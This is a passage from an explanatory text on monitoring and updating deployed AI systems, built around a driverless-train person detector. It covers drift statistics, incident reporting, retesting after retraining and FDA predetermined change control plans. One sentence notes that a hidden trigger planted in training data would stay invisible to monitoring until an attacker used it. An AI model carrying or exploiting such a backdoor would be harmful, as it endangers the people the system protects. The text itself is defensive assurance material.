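Measurements that change before anyone gets hurt give an earlier warning. Suppose the detector first reports people at an average distance of 400 metres, with a standard deviation of 60 metres, and dirt on the lenses reduces the average to 370. After 50 encounters, or about five weeks, the standard error of the average is 8.5 metres, so the 30-metre drop is unlikely to be chance. The company can clean the lenses while every train is still stopping in time.

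The company can track some warning signs without knowing the right answer, such as the brightness of the images, the number of alarms per journey and how often the camera and lidar disagree. But these signs are ambiguous, because autumn leaves may change the images without affecting the detector. If the company checks 100 statistics every day and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it will get one false alarm a day on average, and its staff may stop investigating them. These measurements also reveal only gradual or widespread changes. For example, a hidden trigger planted in the training data would leave the average distance unchanged until an attacker used it.

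A company can also learn from other companies' failures if those companies report them. According to Rao and colleagues, AI incident databases each use their own criteria, no central body collects the reports, and companies have little incentive to submit any. News coverage heavily influences which cases become known, so the known cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Participants were unsure what to do once a monitor found an anomaly.

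The rail company can settle that for its own trains before the detector enters service. It might require a report whenever the system first detects someone at less than 270 metres who was visible earlier, and require the control room manager to switch the detector off after two such reports in a month. DoD requires military programmes to define in advance what will trigger new operational testing after fielding. It also wants fielded systems to be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode, but it sets no general thresholds for retesting or for switching back.

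### Why an update can void the evidence

Monitoring will eventually give the company a reason to change the detector. Suppose the supplier retrains it on images from the past winter. The 30,000 staged encounters without a miss were evidence about the old parameters, which retraining has changed. The new version may detect people in snow but no longer detect people lying down.

A change outside the model can have the same effect. New camera software may sharpen the images, or a supplier may compress the model to save memory. If a language model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may install a new version on its own schedule. The buyer of a repair agent therefore needs a contract that keeps the current version in place until the buyer has tested the next one.

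The company has three ways to deal with an update:

| Approach | What the company does | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retest | Repeats the whole test programme on the new version | Gives direct evidence about the version in use | Slow and costly, so it discourages useful updates |
| Regression tests and a bounded-change argument | Repeats the old tests and argues that the change cannot have made anything else worse | Cheap for small, well-understood changes | Rarely convincing after retraining |
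| Changes approved in advance | Follows a plan that the approving authority accepted before release | Fast, with criteria set before anyone knows the results | Covers only changes that someone foresaw |

A full retest costs less than the original test if the company recorded its staged encounters, because a computer can replay the recordings to the new version in a day. The replay is a valid test only if the supplier has not trained on the recordings, and it covers only the conditions in which the company made them. The driver trial is harder to repeat by computer. If the new version warns earlier or gives more false alarms, the company has to test again how drivers respond.

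Regression tests check that a system can still do what it did before. To draw a wider conclusion from them, the company needs a limit on how much the update can have changed. Let $r$ be the probability that the new version misses a person whom the old one would have found. Every miss by the new version is either one of these or a miss that both versions share, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + r$$

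For some changes, engineers can show that $r$ is zero. If they only lower the alarm threshold, the detector still reports everyone it reported before. It may give more false alarms, but its miss rate cannot increase, so the old evidence about misses remains valid. The same holds if they add a second sensor that can trigger a warning but cannot suppress one.

Retraining provides no such limit, so the company would have to estimate $r$ from tests. If the new version misses nobody in 30,000 recordings, $r$ is at most 1 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. Adding the old version's limit gives a total of 2 in 10,000, at only 90 percent confidence. The company would do better to treat the replay as a full test of the new version, which gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. The bounded-change argument therefore saves work only when the design limits $r$.

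### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have the most developed system for approving changes before they happen. The US Food and Drug Administration traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Significant changes generally require a new application, but a predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make specified changes without one.

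FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. A description lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new patients or accepting images from another scanner. A protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and install the update. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The plan can also name what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or measured drift.

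The tests compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. The comparison with the original prevents slow decline. If each update were compared only with its predecessor and could be one percentage point less sensitive, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without any of them failing. If a version misses its pass mark for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not install the update.

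*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a diagnostic tool for lung fibrosis, made under such a plan. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original and perform no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give a manufacturer blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but does not specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

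Only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 (5.4 percent) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. Public information on 28 percent of the plans lacked at least one of the four elements the researchers looked for. There is therefore little evidence yet on whether devices with a plan stay safer than others.

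### The train detector after an update

The rail company could write a similar plan before its detector enters service. It might allow the supplier to retrain the same network on new images from the same cameras, on these conditions:

- The new version misses nobody in 30,000 withheld recordings.
- It misses nobody in 3,000 newly staged encounters, including some in each subgroup.
- It reports people no later, on average, than the original version and the one before it.
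- It runs silently for a month beside the old version, and staff review every disagreement.
- The old version stays installed so that the control room can return to it at once.

The new encounters are included in case a supplier has gradually adapted its model to the recordings. There are too few of them to show that a version meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, but they would very probably reveal a version that misses 1 person in 500.

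This plan would not let the company use the detector in snow, even if the supplier retrained it for snow. The original approval required staff to switch it off in snow, so using it then would change the operating conditions and need a new claim, new tests and a new decision.

Frequent updates also give a bad version more chances to pass. Suppose the supplier delivers a new version every month and each has exactly the permitted miss rate. A test at 95 percent confidence has a 5 percent chance of passing each one, so the chance that at least one passes within a year is 46 percent if the results are independent. To keep the yearly chance at 5 percent, the company would need about 54,600 clean encounters for every update. It may be safer to accept two updates a year and test them thoroughly.

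### Can monitoring replace testing before release?

Tests never reproduce real use exactly, whereas monitoring after release shows how a system handles real inputs, real users and unexpected events. A company could therefore release a system early, watch it closely and fix what goes wrong, and much commercial AI has improved this way. The National Academies study for the Air Force describes how companies test continually and refine their systems quickly based on user feedback, and it recommends that the Air Force do the same wherever possible. It adds that the companies can tolerate the risk of failure because the consequences are acceptable. Developers of a program that drafts memos, for example, may well learn more from a month of real use than from a year of laboratory tests.

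The same approach fails for the driverless train because the company would learn the miss rate by counting people the detector missed. If the untested detector misses 1 person in 100, the first miss will come after 100 encounters on average, or about ten weeks. Even if the monitor works perfectly and the company stops every train within the hour, someone may already be dead.

If the company starts with a few trains, the detector encounters people less often, and the company has more time to respond to early signs such as shorter detection distances. But the first miss still comes after 100 encounters on average, whether those take ten weeks or two years, so a staged release can prevent a second death far more reliably than the first. The company can avoid exposing people to this risk by running the detector silently while drivers remain responsible, but that is a form of testing before release.

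Monitoring also helps only if someone can act on what it reveals. The rail company can switch its detector off, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded. A participant in NIST's workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Monitoring can still help warn people about a dangerous fault in such a model.
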